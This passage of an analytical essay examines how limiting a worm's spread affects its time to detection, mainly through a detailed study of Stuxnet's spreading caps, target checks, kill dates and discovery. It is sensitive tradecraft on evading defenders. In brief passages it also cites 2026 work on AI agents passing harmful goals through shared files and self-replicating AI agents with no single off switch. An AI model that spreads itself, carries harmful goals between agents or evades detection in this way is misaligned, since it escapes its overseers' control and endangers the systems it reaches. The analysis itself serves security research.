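Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die and a w of 0.9. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, using the resource every year gives a value of 5.47, waiting for a six gives 2.94, and the best threshold, three, gives 5.77. If stealth rises to 0.8, using the resource no longer makes it less likely to survive, so the owner should use it every year, for a value of 12.50. High stealth therefore favors acting early, while high persistence favors waiting. Waiting is also more worthwhile when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

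In the exposure model, limiting a worm's spread could help it stay unnoticed. If detection is the only way to lose access and h stays at 0.00001, a worm that stays on fifty hosts has an 83 percent chance of going unnoticed for a year. The chance is 56 percent for a worm that starts on ten hosts and doubles every 60 days, and almost zero for one that doubles every 30 days. By Axelrod and Iliev's rule, the worm on fifty hosts is worth releasing for smaller stakes than the others.

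Axelrod and Iliev apply the rule to Stuxnet without estimating any of the numbers. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's developer has a fix, and Stuxnet's creators could have lost the use of one at any time. Axelrod and Iliev therefore think its persistence was probably low. They consider its stealth comparatively good, since it went undetected for 17 months, and the stakes were high because the attackers wanted to delay Iran before it could build a nuclear weapon. All three factors favour immediate use, which is apparently what happened. In The Conversation's *New cyber attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*, the security expert Allan Woodward said the model fits past examples well.

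That fit is weak evidence, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew the outcome when they judged the inputs. The attack's planners had to estimate stealth beforehand, whereas the 17 months were known only afterward. Low persistence is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's report that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers. If Stuxnet's four flaws were similar and independent of each other, the chance that all of them would escape rediscovery for three years was at least 81 percent. Routine software updates could still have closed them, but the risk of rediscovery alone would not have forced the attackers to hurry.

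*Assessing the Intentions and Timing of Malware* (Maheux, 2014) sorts eight examples by stealth and persistence. They range from the first computer virus in 1971 to a case of cyberwarfare in 2012, which shows that analysts can apply the two terms to very different programs. Eight known cases are too few to test whether stealth and persistence predict when attackers act.

### Assumptions that may not hold

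Most of the spreading models assume uniform mixing, meaning any infected machine is equally likely to meet any other. This is reasonable for random scanning, and Eshghi and colleagues also defend it for phones that infect others nearby. It is much less suitable for a worm that depends on shared folders or USB sticks, because such a worm may infect every machine in one office and then have no way to reach others.

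*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations in which AI agents passed harmful goals to one another through shared files and other material. In groups of 30 agents, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps, because an agent had to come across infected material first. A few agents did most of the spreading. The groups were too small to show how a worm would spread through thousands of organisations. If a worm did grow this steadily, starting on ten hosts and adding one every two days, it would last about 507 days at the assumed h and reach only 263 hosts.

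The exposure formula also treats detections as independent, so a thousand hosts are exactly a thousand times as risky as one. But Code Red's victims compared notes on mailing lists, and each report made the others easier to interpret. Suppose h grows in proportion to the number of hosts and equals 0.00001 at fifty. The worm that doubles every 30 days then lasts about 160 days instead of 220 and reaches 400 hosts instead of 1,600, while the worm that stays on fifty hosts is unaffected. Clustering can have the opposite effect, since a hundred infected machines in one office with no security staff may be little riskier than one.

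The assumption that h is the same for every worm is harder to defend. According to Axelrod and Iliev, the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without anyone detecting it. If it grew exponentially from one machine over 60 days, it accumulated about 1.7 million host-days. If h were 0.00001, its chance of going unnoticed would have been about one in 30 million. Code Red's first version probably accumulated only 10,000 to 25,000 host-days before eEye described it. These are crude estimates from one outbreak each, but they suggest that h can vary about a hundredfold between worms.

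The risk may also change during a single worm's life. A host can be most conspicuous at the moment of infection, when the new copy might crash the machine or set off an alarm. If all of the risk came at that moment, fifty quiet infected hosts would add no further risk over time, and halving the growth rate would exactly double the time before detection. A published report about a related worm could suddenly raise h on every host, because analysts would know what to look for.

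Finally, the exposure model stops at the first recognition, which assumes that one discovery exposes every copy. Recognition gives defenders a sample to search for, but they still have to find the other infected machines. In the infection tree that Wang and colleagues modelled, a randomly captured host exposes only about three machines, itself included, out of possibly thousands. An attacker who can change the remaining copies may keep some of them running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents that copy themselves would have no single off switch.

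Models from 2026 keep many of these simplifications. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes coding agents that save harmful skills to a library and reuse them. Its branching model gives every infected skill the same parameters in every round, which the paper acknowledges is an approximation. In *AgentWorm* (2026), each infected AI agent has a constant 5 percent chance of being cleaned per cycle, however many others are infected. Its reproduction number is between 21 and 32, so high that stealth would not determine whether the outbreak survives. The paper also states that any value above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. That is true in its equations, but a real outbreak that starts with only a few infected agents can still die out.

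*Internet malware propagation* (2026) models a trade-off for the defender, not the attacker. In its example, the cheapest way to control malware on connected household and industrial devices puts about 89 percent of the effort into treating infected devices and 11 percent into protecting the rest. A model of a cautious worm would need to let the attacker choose a rate of spread that also changes h. The exposure formula could then show whether the time gained by spreading slowly outweighs the lost growth, but only if h were measured from real infections.

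## The limits and checks found in Stuxnet's code

Stuxnet was built to damage gas centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium. The centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. Small industrial computers called Siemens controllers operated the equipment. Stuxnet changed the program on these controllers and sent the operators normal readings during the sabotage.

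Engineers write such programs on Windows computers with Siemens's Step 7 software. According to Symantec, the security firm whose February 2011 dossier describes the code in detail, neither the controllers nor those computers were likely to have an internet connection. The worm had to reach them in stages, perhaps from a contractor's laptop to an office network and then by USB stick to an engineer's computer. Its makers could not count on sending it instructions once it was there, so they had to write most of their restraints into the code in advance.

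Stuxnet's developers released at least four versions. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) describes the oldest known version, 0.5, which someone submitted to a malware scanning service in November 2007. Version 1.001 dates from June 2009, 1.100 from March 2010 and 1.101 from April 2010. Version 0.5 attacked the centrifuges by closing valves, while the 1.x versions changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors. Symantec's dossier mainly describes the March 2010 version.

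### Limits on spreading

Stuxnet deleted its own files from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers. According to Symantec, an infected computer copied the worm to sticks only during the first 21 days after its own infection. A stick needed at least 5 megabytes of free space and at least three files already on it, and the worm skipped a stick that it had only just infected. Symantec gives no reason for the three-file rule, but a stick already in use is more likely to be carried to another computer.

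Most of these numbers were settings, stored in a small block of values that each copy of Stuxnet carried. The block included the start of the 21-day period, the minimum number of files, the free space required and the last permitted date. One value controlled whether the worm infected a stick or cleaned it, and another let it infect sticks without checking the time. The makers could release a stricter or looser worm by changing a few values, without rewriting the program.

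The cap of three applied to each stick, so one computer could infect more than three others. If people plugged five sticks into an infected computer during its 21 days, those sticks could carry the worm to as many as fifteen machines. Symantec also lists no check that would have stopped a cleaned stick from picking up a new copy later. The reproduction number depended on both the cap and the number of sticks people used.

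The cap also did not affect spreading over a network. Versions 1.x could copy themselves through shared folders, two flaws in Windows, and servers running WinCC, the Siemens software operators use to monitor a plant. They also infected Step 7 projects, the folders where engineers keep a controller's program. These routes all stayed inside a local network or relied on something a person carried or sent. Stuxnet did not try random internet addresses, so it produced none of the failed connections that made Code Red easy to notice.

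This restricted where the worm could go next but not how far it could spread in total. Companies exchange USB sticks and project files with suppliers and customers, and a copy carried to another company this way could start spreading again on the local network there. Symantec concluded that Stuxnet had spread beyond its original victims through their work with partner organisations.

Stuxnet tried one of the two Windows flaws, which the Conficker worm had also used, only where the antivirus definitions dated from before 2009. It also checked the dates of two Windows files, apparently to skip machines that already had the patch. It infected a Step 7 project only if someone had used it in the past three and a half years, and it skipped the example projects that come with the software.

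Version 0.5 had a much narrower way of spreading. It spread only through Step 7 project archives, which it infected on the computer's own disk and on any USB stick that somebody plugged in. A new computer became infected when an engineer opened an infected project in Step 7. This served as a target check because the worm could not infect computers without Step 7.

Versions 1.x had no such restriction. Before installing, they checked that the machine ran a suitable 32-bit version of Windows, that the date was before a cutoff, and that a marker was absent from the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings. Symantec believes the marker meant "do not infect", which would have let the makers protect chosen machines. None of these tests related to centrifuges, so an accountant's computer in another country would pass them as easily as an engineer's at Natanz.

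Stuxnet's makers could have limited its spread more precisely by letting it install only on computers with Step 7 or WinCC, since each copy already reported whether it had found this software when it contacted its command server. But that would have blocked most of the routes to the target, because an office computer without Step 7 might be the only machine that shared a network or a USB stick with the engineer's computer. Stuxnet therefore installed itself on many computers where its payload had no effect.

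### Checks before the sabotage

The payload was far more selective. It had to pass several tests in turn, and the two branches of Stuxnet looked for different equipment.

| What the worm tested | Version 0.5 | Versions 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the computer | Step 7 | Step 7 |
| Controller | Siemens 417 | Siemens 315-2 |
| Equipment | Device labels in the format used at Natanz | At least 33 frequency drives from two makers |
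| Operation | Steady running, in some cases for weeks | 807 to 1,210 hertz for about 13 days |

A frequency drive controls a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current. Versions 1.x searched a controller's configuration for the identification numbers of two makes of drive, from Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. The sabotage code was written for up to six network modules with 31 drives on each, so a plant with a single module could not reach the minimum of 33 drives.

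After infecting a controller, the worm counted messages that showed a drive running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It needed more than a million and counted no more than 60 a minute, so this took at least about 13 days. It then raised the maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz for about 15 minutes and let the plant return to normal. About 27 days later, it cut the frequency to 2 hertz and then set it to 1,064, which took about 50 minutes in total. The two attacks kept alternating every 27 days. At that pace, a controller would undergo 14 attacks in its first year, lasting less than eight hours in total.

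Version 0.5 identified its target by the labels that engineers give every device in a Step 7 project. It searched for labels like PV-A21-8-160, which stands for a valve in module A21, in cascade 8, at centrifuge 160. A cascade is a group of centrifuges joined by pipes. The module had to be one of A21 to A28, and McDonald and colleagues point out that public descriptions of Natanz mention A24, A26 and A28.

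The numbers in the labels also had to fit a layout of up to 18 cascades, each with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The code specified how many centrifuges belonged in each stage, from 2 in the first to 24 in the tenth. But it accepted hyphens, underscores, spaces or nothing between the parts of a label, and three ways of numbering the centrifuges. The worm's makers seem to have known more about the plant's layout than about how consistently its engineers typed the labels.

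The worm then rated the cascades by their configuration and chose the best six. It repeated the identification whenever an engineer loaded a new program onto the controller, in case the plant had changed. Even after a match, it waited for steady operation. Every cascade had to be shut down or have run for at least three days. In addition, either one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days. Most of the pressure readings also had to be in the expected range.

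Despite these checks, versions 1.x could still affect other plants, because they contained an incomplete form of the older attack on 417 controllers. In Symantec's step-by-step account, the worm wrote this code to a 417 controller when an engineer updated the controller from an infected computer, without first looking for signs of Natanz. The code never ran, because one function was missing. But if the controller had a data block with the same number as one of Stuxnet's, the worm would change three bytes in it and might disrupt the machinery. Elsewhere in the dossier, Symantec writes that the worm never purposefully copied this code to a controller, and that the exact conditions for copying were not established. The dossier contains no report of such an accident, but the leftover code shows that the makers had not tested every part of the worm to make sure it was safe on other people's equipment.

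### What each date stopped

Several dates in Stuxnet's code each ended a specific part of its activity, though people often treat one of them as the day the whole worm switched itself off.

| Date | Version | What ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2009 | 0.5 | Contact with the command servers |
| 4 July 2009 | 0.5 | Spreading |
| 1 June 2011 | 1.x | Copying through a flaw in the Windows print service |
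| 24 June 2012 | 1.x | Installing on new computers and copying to USB sticks |
| 1 January 2030 | 1.x | Copying through the flaw that Conficker had used |

For almost six months in 2009, version 0.5 could still spread but no longer reported to its servers or downloaded updates from them. Copies on the same network could still pass updates to each other if somebody brought an update in, for example on a USB stick. McDonald and colleagues do not explain why the contact with the servers ended early. Ending it early would have let the makers abandon the servers while the worm was still active.

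The date in 2030 had little practical effect, because a copy that arrived through the old flaw after 24 June 2012 would still check the date and exit without installing.

Stuxnet contained a routine for removing itself, but Symantec describes no date on which installed copies did so, and no date on which an infected controller stopped the sabotage. A controller runs its program without help from the Windows computer, so at a plant infected before the summer of 2012, the attacks could apparently have continued afterwards. All of the Windows dates relied on the computer's clock, as Code Red's schedule did.

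### Why the makers held back

The code shows what the limits did but not why the makers included them. Analysts have suggested that the makers wanted to stay hidden, to avoid damage to others, or to use the dates to retire old versions. A single limit can serve more than one of these purposes.

The dates suggest that the stop date was meant to retire the old version. Version 0.5 was due to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. The makers built its successor twelve days earlier, on 22 June, and the new version infected its first known computer the next day. The scanning service already had version 0.5 in November 2007, so the makers must have set the stop date at least nineteen months ahead. They seem either to have planned the handover long in advance or to have finished the new version because the old one was about to expire.

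*The Day The Stuxnet Died*, published on the security firm Kaspersky's site Securelist, explains the later dates in a similar way. Kaspersky infers that the makers probably expected to have updated Stuxnet well before June 2011 and to have retired or replaced it by 24 June 2012. A security magazine had described the flaw in the print service in April 2009, so Microsoft might have fixed it at any time. It therefore made sense for the makers to plan on not needing the flaw for more than two years.

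This explanation is weaker for the 2012 date. It falls three years and two days after the makers built version 1.001, so it may simply be a round three-year limit. They also had a faster way to replace old copies. When two infected computers on a network compared versions, the newer copy replaced the older one, and the makers released new versions in March and April 2010 without waiting for old copies to expire. The date may also have had some private meaning. Researchers writing on Securelist found that Duqu, a related spying program, contains a number that reads as 24 June 1982, exactly thirty years earlier.

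Some evidence suggests that the makers also adjusted a date when it became inconvenient. Symantec reports that the April 2010 version postponed the end of spreading by USB stick, but does not give the new date. McDonald and colleagues list 24 June 2012 for all 1.x versions, so Symantec may have meant a different setting. Retiring old versions would explain the dates, but not why the worm deleted itself from a stick after three infections or counted frequency drives.

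Richard Clarke, counterterrorism chief under three American presidents, thought lawyers had wanted to prevent damage to others. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*, an interview from early 2012, he said the worm felt like the work of "a team of Washington lawyers". He had sat through many meetings where such lawyers reviewed covert operations and always wanted to limit the effects. The laws of armed conflict require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to weigh the harm to civilians, which gives lawyers a reason to want such limits.

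Clarke said Stuxnet checked whether the network had an industrial control system, whether Siemens made it, whether it ran Step 7, and whether it was connected to a motor from one of two companies. Symantec found roughly the same checks, but the two companies made drives rather than motors, and Clarke left out the minimum number of drives and the frequency at which they had to run. He said that only Natanz could meet all four conditions. Symantec was more cautious, pointing out that waterworks, ventilation systems and gas pipelines also use frequency drives. The summary of its dossier still gave a gas pipeline or a power plant as examples of the target.

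His experience makes him worth listening to on how such operations win approval, but he inferred the lawyers' role from the finished worm and did not claim to have seen anyone review it. The White House told the magazine that it does not comment on classified intelligence matters.

The versions of Stuxnet that spread around the world were not due to stop until 24 June 2012, two years after the worm became public. Clarke was therefore wrong to believe, in an interview published before that date, that the worm escaped because its built-in time limit had failed. He thought the limit had failed possibly because many computers with pirated software have their clocks set to the wrong year. A wrong clock could only have kept the worm spreading after the 2012 date.

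A commentary by ABC News (2011) also called the limits "collateral damage controls", unusual among hackers but common in some countries' covert programs. It argued that they had failed because the designers cared more about the attack than about pleasing the lawyers. The commentary mentions an instruction for the worm to kill itself in 2009, which fits version 0.5 but not versions 1.x, though no public analysis of version 0.5 existed at the time. The claim that the controls failed is only half right. The worm reached outsiders, but by Clarke's own account it did not damage their equipment, and the payload checks were meant to prevent damage.

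Those checks would have been useful even if no lawyers had been involved. The sabotage code sent settings for two particular makes of drive and would have achieved little with other equipment. The long wait may have ensured that the plant was running normally, when a change of speed does the most harm. The minimum of 33 drives is harder to explain on engineering grounds. It looks like a way to exclude smaller plants that used the same parts, though the makers could have wanted that as much for secrecy as for legal reasons, since a ruined pump at a waterworks would have brought in investigators.

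Legal caution can also work against secrecy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Yet another reason to keep the lawyers out of cyberops*, a reply to Clarke, complained that covert operations are anything but covert once government lawyers have finished with them. Stuxnet's target checks illustrate the problem, because they named an Iranian manufacturer and, in version 0.5, the modules of a particular plant. But nobody could read those checks without a copy of the worm and months of work, and until then they helped keep the worm unnoticed.

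Secrecy explains more of the code than the other two motives do. The attackers needed months of small attacks to wear out a large number of centrifuges, and the operators would have stopped the attacks if they had found the cause. This accounts for the false readings, the 27 days between attacks and the rule about old antivirus definitions, which lawyers would have had no reason to request and which did not help retire old versions. Version 0.5 left out some modules when it found security software, and versions 1.x stopped installing when they recognised a security product they could not bypass. The cap of three and the 21-day limit are also consistent with secrecy, because both reduced the number of infected sticks in circulation, although they would also have reduced the number of bystanders infected.

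Even so, the makers did not always put secrecy first. Version 0.5 contained a component that crashed the computer 20 days after installation to force a restart. McDonald and colleagues do not say why. A single crash might not have worried anyone using a Windows computer at the time, but a deliberate one is odd in a program that was otherwise so careful.

The change between versions is the strongest evidence that Stuxnet's makers did not value secrecy above everything else. Version 0.5 could spread only through project files, but version 1.001 had six ways of spreading. McDonald and colleagues take this, together with the new method of sabotage, as a sign that the first version had not fully achieved its goals. The makers accepted thousands of idle copies on outsiders' computers, each of which raised the risk of discovery, in return for a better chance of reaching Natanz.

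Stuxnet's makers did not loosen the checks on the payload to the same extent. Apart from the leftover 417 code, versions 1.x still attacked only plants that closely resembled Natanz. The makers evidently accepted infecting bystanders' computers, but not wrecking their machinery. That fits Clarke's explanation, since the lawyers in his account would have worried more about damage than about idle files. A desire for secrecy explains it almost as well, because people investigate broken machinery sooner than a file that does nothing. Symantec thought the attackers might have seen infections outside the target as something they had to accept, and that they had probably completed their initial attack before anyone found the worm.

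## How far Stuxnet spread and what exposed it

Stuxnet comes close to a natural experiment in limiting a worm's spread, because all of its known versions targeted the same plant, but version 0.5 spread by one slow route and the later versions by six. The dates below come from Symantec's dossier and from the paper on version 0.5 by McDonald and colleagues.

| Version | How it spread | First known date | Recognised | Time between |
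|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Step 7 project files only | 15 November 2007 | February 2013 | 63 months |
| 1.001 | Project files, USB sticks through Windows' Autorun feature, shared folders, two Windows flaws, WinCC servers | 23 June 2009 | 17 June 2010 | 359 days |
| 1.100 | As 1.001, but with a zero-day on the USB sticks instead of Autorun | 23 March 2010 | 17 June 2010 | 86 days |
| 1.101 | As 1.100 | 26 April 2010 | 17 June 2010 | 52 days |

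The first known date for the 1.x versions is the date of the first recorded infection, while for version 0.5 it is the day someone submitted a sample to a public scanning service. Version 0.5 may have been running since November 2005, when its makers registered its command servers, so 63 months is a minimum.

The three later versions in the table share a recognition date, so the last to appear was bound to have the shortest time unnoticed. Their times are therefore not evidence that bolder versions were caught sooner, though the table seems to show this. Only comparing version 0.5 with the later versions could reveal much about whether restraint delayed discovery, and how much it reveals depends on how far each version spread and what led to the discovery.

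### Contagion through project files

Version 0.5 is the closest real counterpart to the contagion worm that Staniford's group had proposed, because it spread only in projects that engineers were already sharing by USB stick or email. In September 2010, Symantec's Nicolas Falliere found that the later versions also used this route (The Register, 2010).

Few people had reason to suspect such a file. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control security who had analysed Stuxnet's payload in 2010, writes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the infected project looked legitimate, or at worst pirated. The only odd thing about it was the missing copyright notice and licence terms.

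Unlike a pure contagion worm, version 0.5 also made its own connections, which a network monitor might have noticed. It reported new infections to four command servers, whose front pages were disguised as an advertising agency's, and tried to contact every machine on the local network to pass on updates.

In early 2013, Symantec reported that its sensors had detected a small number of dormant copies of Stuxnet 0.5 worldwide over the previous year, all inside project files. According to Softpedia, 47 percent were in Iran, 21 percent in the United States and 9 percent in Italy, with others in Germany and Luxembourg. The figures show that infected projects crossed borders without anybody recognising them, but not where version 0.5 once ran, because engineers can keep copying an old archive long after the worm inside it has stopped spreading.

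### Counting the infections

Symantec measured the spread of Stuxnet's later versions by monitoring traffic to the worm's command servers from 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected hosts, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, behind more than 40,000 external IP addresses in over 155 countries. The count left out every computer that could not reach the internet. From 22 August it showed no new infections in Iran, probably because Iran had blocked the connections. The true total was therefore higher, and Iran's share may have been too.

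The other source is a log that Stuxnet kept inside each copy of itself. Whenever it infected a computer, it added the machine's name, network and the time to the log in the new copy, so each copy carried a list of the machines on its path. By February 2011, Symantec had collected 3,280 distinct samples, and their logs contained about 12,000 infections on Windows networks with 1,800 different domain names. All the paths led back to ten initial infections in five organisations.

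Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* conflated the two figures and attributed all 100,000 infections to those ten machines. That may be true, but Symantec had traced only about one in eight of the infections to them.

Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* named the five organisations that Symantec had left unnamed. Kaspersky had collected more than 2,000 files of its own and matched the network names in them to Iranian companies.

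| Company | Seeded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic, automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 | Less spread than from Behpajooh in March 2010 |
| Behpajooh, industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 | Hardly any spread in 2009 or May 2010, but 69 percent of all traced infections from March 2010 |
| Neda, industrial automation | July 2009 | Never left the company, according to the logs |
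| Control-Gostar Jahed, industrial automation | July 2009 | Never left the company |
| "Kala", probably the centrifuge developer Kalaye Electric | May 2010, on three computers | Less spread than from Behpajooh in March 2010 |

Four of the five were the kind of contractor that works inside clients' plants. Langner argues that the attackers chose such firms because they were much easier to infect than Natanz and because their engineers would eventually carry the worm into it.

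The logs also contain errors. Kaspersky dates the infection at Control-Gostar Jahed to 7 July 2009, while Symantec dates it to 19 July. The first computer at Foolad Technic apparently caught the worm only 12 hours after its makers built it, and Kaspersky thinks this nearly rules out delivery by USB stick. Symantec warns that time zones and wrong clocks may have distorted the recorded times, and an error of even a few hours could affect that conclusion.

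The big outbreak began with one computer at Behpajooh on 23 March 2010. On 24 April the worm passed from there to a network that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. The steelmaker had many computers and links to dozens of other enterprises, and within two or three months the worm had infected thousands of systems. By July this branch of the outbreak had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

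### What 1,200 infections per seed implies

Counts of ten seeds and 12,000 infections are not enough to measure the worm's reproduction number, R. They average 1,200 infections per seed, and the formula for an outbreak that dies out, 1/(1 − R), gives 1,200 when R is 0.9992. But any family tree with these counts gives the same value, whether the outbreak was fading or doubling every week, because 11,990 of the 12,000 machines caught the worm from another machine in the tree. That is an average of 0.9992 infections caused per machine. The average is below one even in a growing outbreak because the newest machines have not had time to infect anything.

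The seeds also differed widely from the average. The March 2010 version had a single seed, which led to about 8,300 traced infections, while the other nine seeds led to about 3,700 in total, or about 410 each. With an R below 1, a chain of 8,300 infections would require either remarkable luck or an R extremely close to 1. R was much more likely to have been well above 1 in some places, such as the steelmaker and its partners, and below 1 in companies that the worm never left.

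If the whole March chain had formed by 20 July, which fits Kaspersky's "two or three months" after the steelmaker's infection, the number of traced hosts doubled about every nine days. An R of 2 would produce this growth with a new generation every ten days, and an R of 3 with one every fifteen. Both intervals are plausible for a worm that people carry on USB sticks, so the total is not enough to determine R. If some of the infections came later, up to February 2011, the growth was slower.

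Symantec's graph of the infections shows mostly straight lines, in which each machine infects only one other. Symantec attributes the lines partly to Stuxnet's limits, such as the cap of three infections per USB stick, but more to the small number of samples. Each recovered copy lists the machines it came through, but not the other machines they infected. If a computer infected three others and analysts obtained a descendant of only one, the graph shows only that one. The lines are therefore weak evidence that Stuxnet barely sustained itself.

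The same problem may lead us to underestimate how successful the 2009 version was, since analysts recovered few copies of it. Newer copies also replaced older ones they connected to on a network, which would have destroyed some of the evidence.

### Crashing computers in Iran

Sergey Ulasen led the investigation at VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus. He described it in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011), an interview with Eugene Kaspersky, whose firm had since hired him.

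The investigation began with a customer in Iran whose computers kept crashing and rebooting. Ulasen first suspected a Windows misconfiguration or a conflict between programs. He changed his mind when he learned that many other computers on the network had the same fault, including some with freshly installed Windows. The usual detection tools found nothing.

VirusBlokAda's partner in Iran had tried to solve the problem himself and then through technical support, without success. He was also a friend of Ulasen's, so he messaged him directly. They spent a Saturday on the phone while Ulasen was at a wedding. The following Monday, Ulasen's team connected to an infected machine and, with some effort, found the worm. Ulasen wondered how things would have turned out if the two had not been friends.

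The story of the rebooting machines has first-hand support. Ulasen blamed the worm for the crashes but did not say which part of it caused them. Version 0.5 had a component that deliberately crashed the computer, but it is unlikely to have caused these crashes, because that version was due to stop infecting computers in July 2009 and some of the affected machines had only just had Windows installed.

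Researchers recognised the worm in stages. Ulasen first tried to alert Microsoft and Realtek, the company whose stolen certificate made the worm's files look genuine, but got no proper response. He then published his findings on VirusBlokAda's website and a security forum. Symantec's timeline dates VirusBlokAda's report to 17 June 2010, although the dossier's summary dates the discovery to July. Symantec added a specific detection for the worm on 13 July. Its software had already been detecting the worm under the generic name "Trojan Horse", so some copies may have set off an alarm without anyone realising what they were. On 6 August, Symantec reported that the worm could hide code on industrial controllers.

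VirusBlokAda described a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files. Only the 2010 versions exploited that flaw, so the copy Ulasen found dated from March or April 2010. The 359 days are how long the 1.x family as a whole stayed hidden. Nobody detected the June 2009 version separately, and it might have stayed hidden longer without its successors.

### The disputed escape from Natanz

In June 2012, David Sanger of The New York Times published a different account of how the worm got out. According to *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, the Irish Times' reprint of his article, American officials told President Obama in the summer of 2010 that an error in the code had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later went online outside the plant, they said, the worm did not detect that its surroundings had changed, and it copied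 itself around the world. One official suspected that the Israelis, who had developed the worm with the Americans, had modified it. Sanger told Michigan Public (2012) that he and his colleagues had at first wrongly assumed that the worm was released outside the plant and worked its way in.

His sources were current and former officials who would not be named. Peterson (2012), in *NY Times Stuxnet Article*, thought the account plausible in most respects but noted that it offered no named source, document or other hard evidence.

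The technical evidence contradicts this account. Langner explains that an infected controller holds only Stuxnet's payload, not the part that spreads, so an engineer's computer could not have caught the worm from it. Stuxnet also never tried random internet addresses. Nor did it spread because a check for new surroundings failed, since versions 1.x had no check that confined them to Natanz.

*Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quotes similar objections from Larry Constantine, who had helped to design some of Siemens's Step 7 tools. Constantine went too far in claiming that the worm was never widespread, and he gave March 2010 as its last revision when there was another in April. He later conceded that he might have some details wrong, but he stood by the point about the controllers. One reader replied that Sanger might have told the story loosely, and that the engineer's computer could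 have caught the worm from the plant's network instead. Constantine answered that engineers in secure plants disconnect a computer from everything before they attach it to a controller.

The infection logs are the strongest evidence against Sanger's version. Every traced path starts at an outside company, the earliest a year before the supposed escape, and the worm had passed from Behpajooh to the steelmaker by April 2010. Langner describes how it could have spread worldwide from there without any error, since some of the contractors who carried it between clients also connected to distant offices through VPNs.

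The logs cover only a fraction of the infections, so a copy may also have entered Natanz and left again with a visitor. But it would have added to an outbreak already under way. Commenting on Sanger's article, Langner suspected that one of its sources was trying to blame somebody else for an unexpected side effect of the worm's design. Kaspersky also mentions "errors or design flaws" that let the worm reach other organisations, but does not identify any. Since Stuxnet reported the addresses and names of infected computers to its makers, Langner thinks they expected it to reach outsiders and accepted this.

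According to Sanger's sources, Obama ordered the attacks to continue after the discovery, and within a week another version disabled just under 1,000 centrifuges. No recovered sample is that late, but McDonald and colleagues say that some versions have never been recovered.

### Whether aggressive spreading caused the discovery

Crashes drew attention to Stuxnet, and even a slow-spreading worm can crash computers. But Stuxnet's spread also helped expose it in two ways. The worm copied itself across the customer's network, and seeing the same fault on many machines convinced Ulasen that he was dealing with malware. If only one engineer's laptop had crashed, someone would probably have just reinstalled Windows. Each additional infected organisation also made it more likely that one of them would have a persistent friend at an antivirus company.

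The versions differed in more than how they spread. The 2010 versions carried several zero-days and stolen certificates, and Langner argues that even an inattentive antivirus researcher would have recognized from these that the file was important. Version 0.5 exploited no flaws in Windows. McDonald and colleagues think different developers wrote much of the code. Langner also suspects that new people took charge who cared less about secrecy. If he is right, the aggressive spreading and the conspicuous code had a common cause, and comparing the versions cannot show how much each contributed to Stuxnet's discovery.

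The 63 months also exaggerate the contrast. Version 0.5 reached its kill date only 597 days after the scanning service received it, about 1.7 times the 359 days of the 1.x family. Both figures are minimums. For the rest of the 63 months, the worm was largely dormant, and its sample sat in a collection where nobody understood it.

Researchers relied on the later versions to recognise version 0.5. According to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*, Symantec came across it as a component that did not fit among its Stuxnet samples. Langner thinks that without the later versions nobody might ever have found it. This supports the case for restraint, since version 0.5 might have stayed hidden much longer if its makers had never released a bolder successor. The date in February 2013 therefore reflects the progress of research on Stuxnet more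 than how visible version 0.5 was.

The spread of the March 2010 version is weak evidence for the effect of its zero-day, because the April version had the same zero-day and five seeds instead of one, yet led to far fewer traced infections. Symantec suggests that the March seed may have landed in a less carefully protected department, or that the samples are misleading. Kaspersky points to the steelmaker. The March version's head start would also have helped. With a doubling time of nine days, infections would grow about fortyfold in the seven weeks between the March seed and most of the later ones.

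The number of computers that version 0.5 infected is the largest unknown in the comparison. At that same doubling time, the traced part of the March outbreak had about 680 hosts on 17 June and some 9,000 accumulated host-days of exposure. Version 0.5 would have reached the same exposure in its 597 days with an average of 15 infected computers, or about 125 if the March figure is scaled up for untraced infections in proportion to Symantec's count of 100,000 hosts. An outbreak smaller than that would be enough to explain why version 0.5 went unnoticed for longer, while a much larger one would mean that each copy was less conspicuous or that its makers were lucky. The few dormant files that Symantec detected suggest a small outbreak, but a file left in an archive doesn't show how many computers once ran the worm, or for how long.

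## Other selective worms and their time to recognition

Stuxnet's slow-spreading and fast-spreading versions had different code and may have had different authors, so comparing them cannot show whether limiting a worm's spread delays its discovery. Seven other programs provide more evidence. Of these, fast16, a worm built in 2005 to falsify engineering calculations, went unexplained the longest.

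### fast16, built in 2005 and explained in 2026

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), published in April by the security firm's research group SentinelLabs, describes malware with two main parts. A carrier program, built on 30 August 2005 according to its timestamp, installs itself as a Windows service and spreads. A driver, built six weeks earlier, does the sabotage. Drivers run inside the operating system, and this one sits between Windows and the disk.

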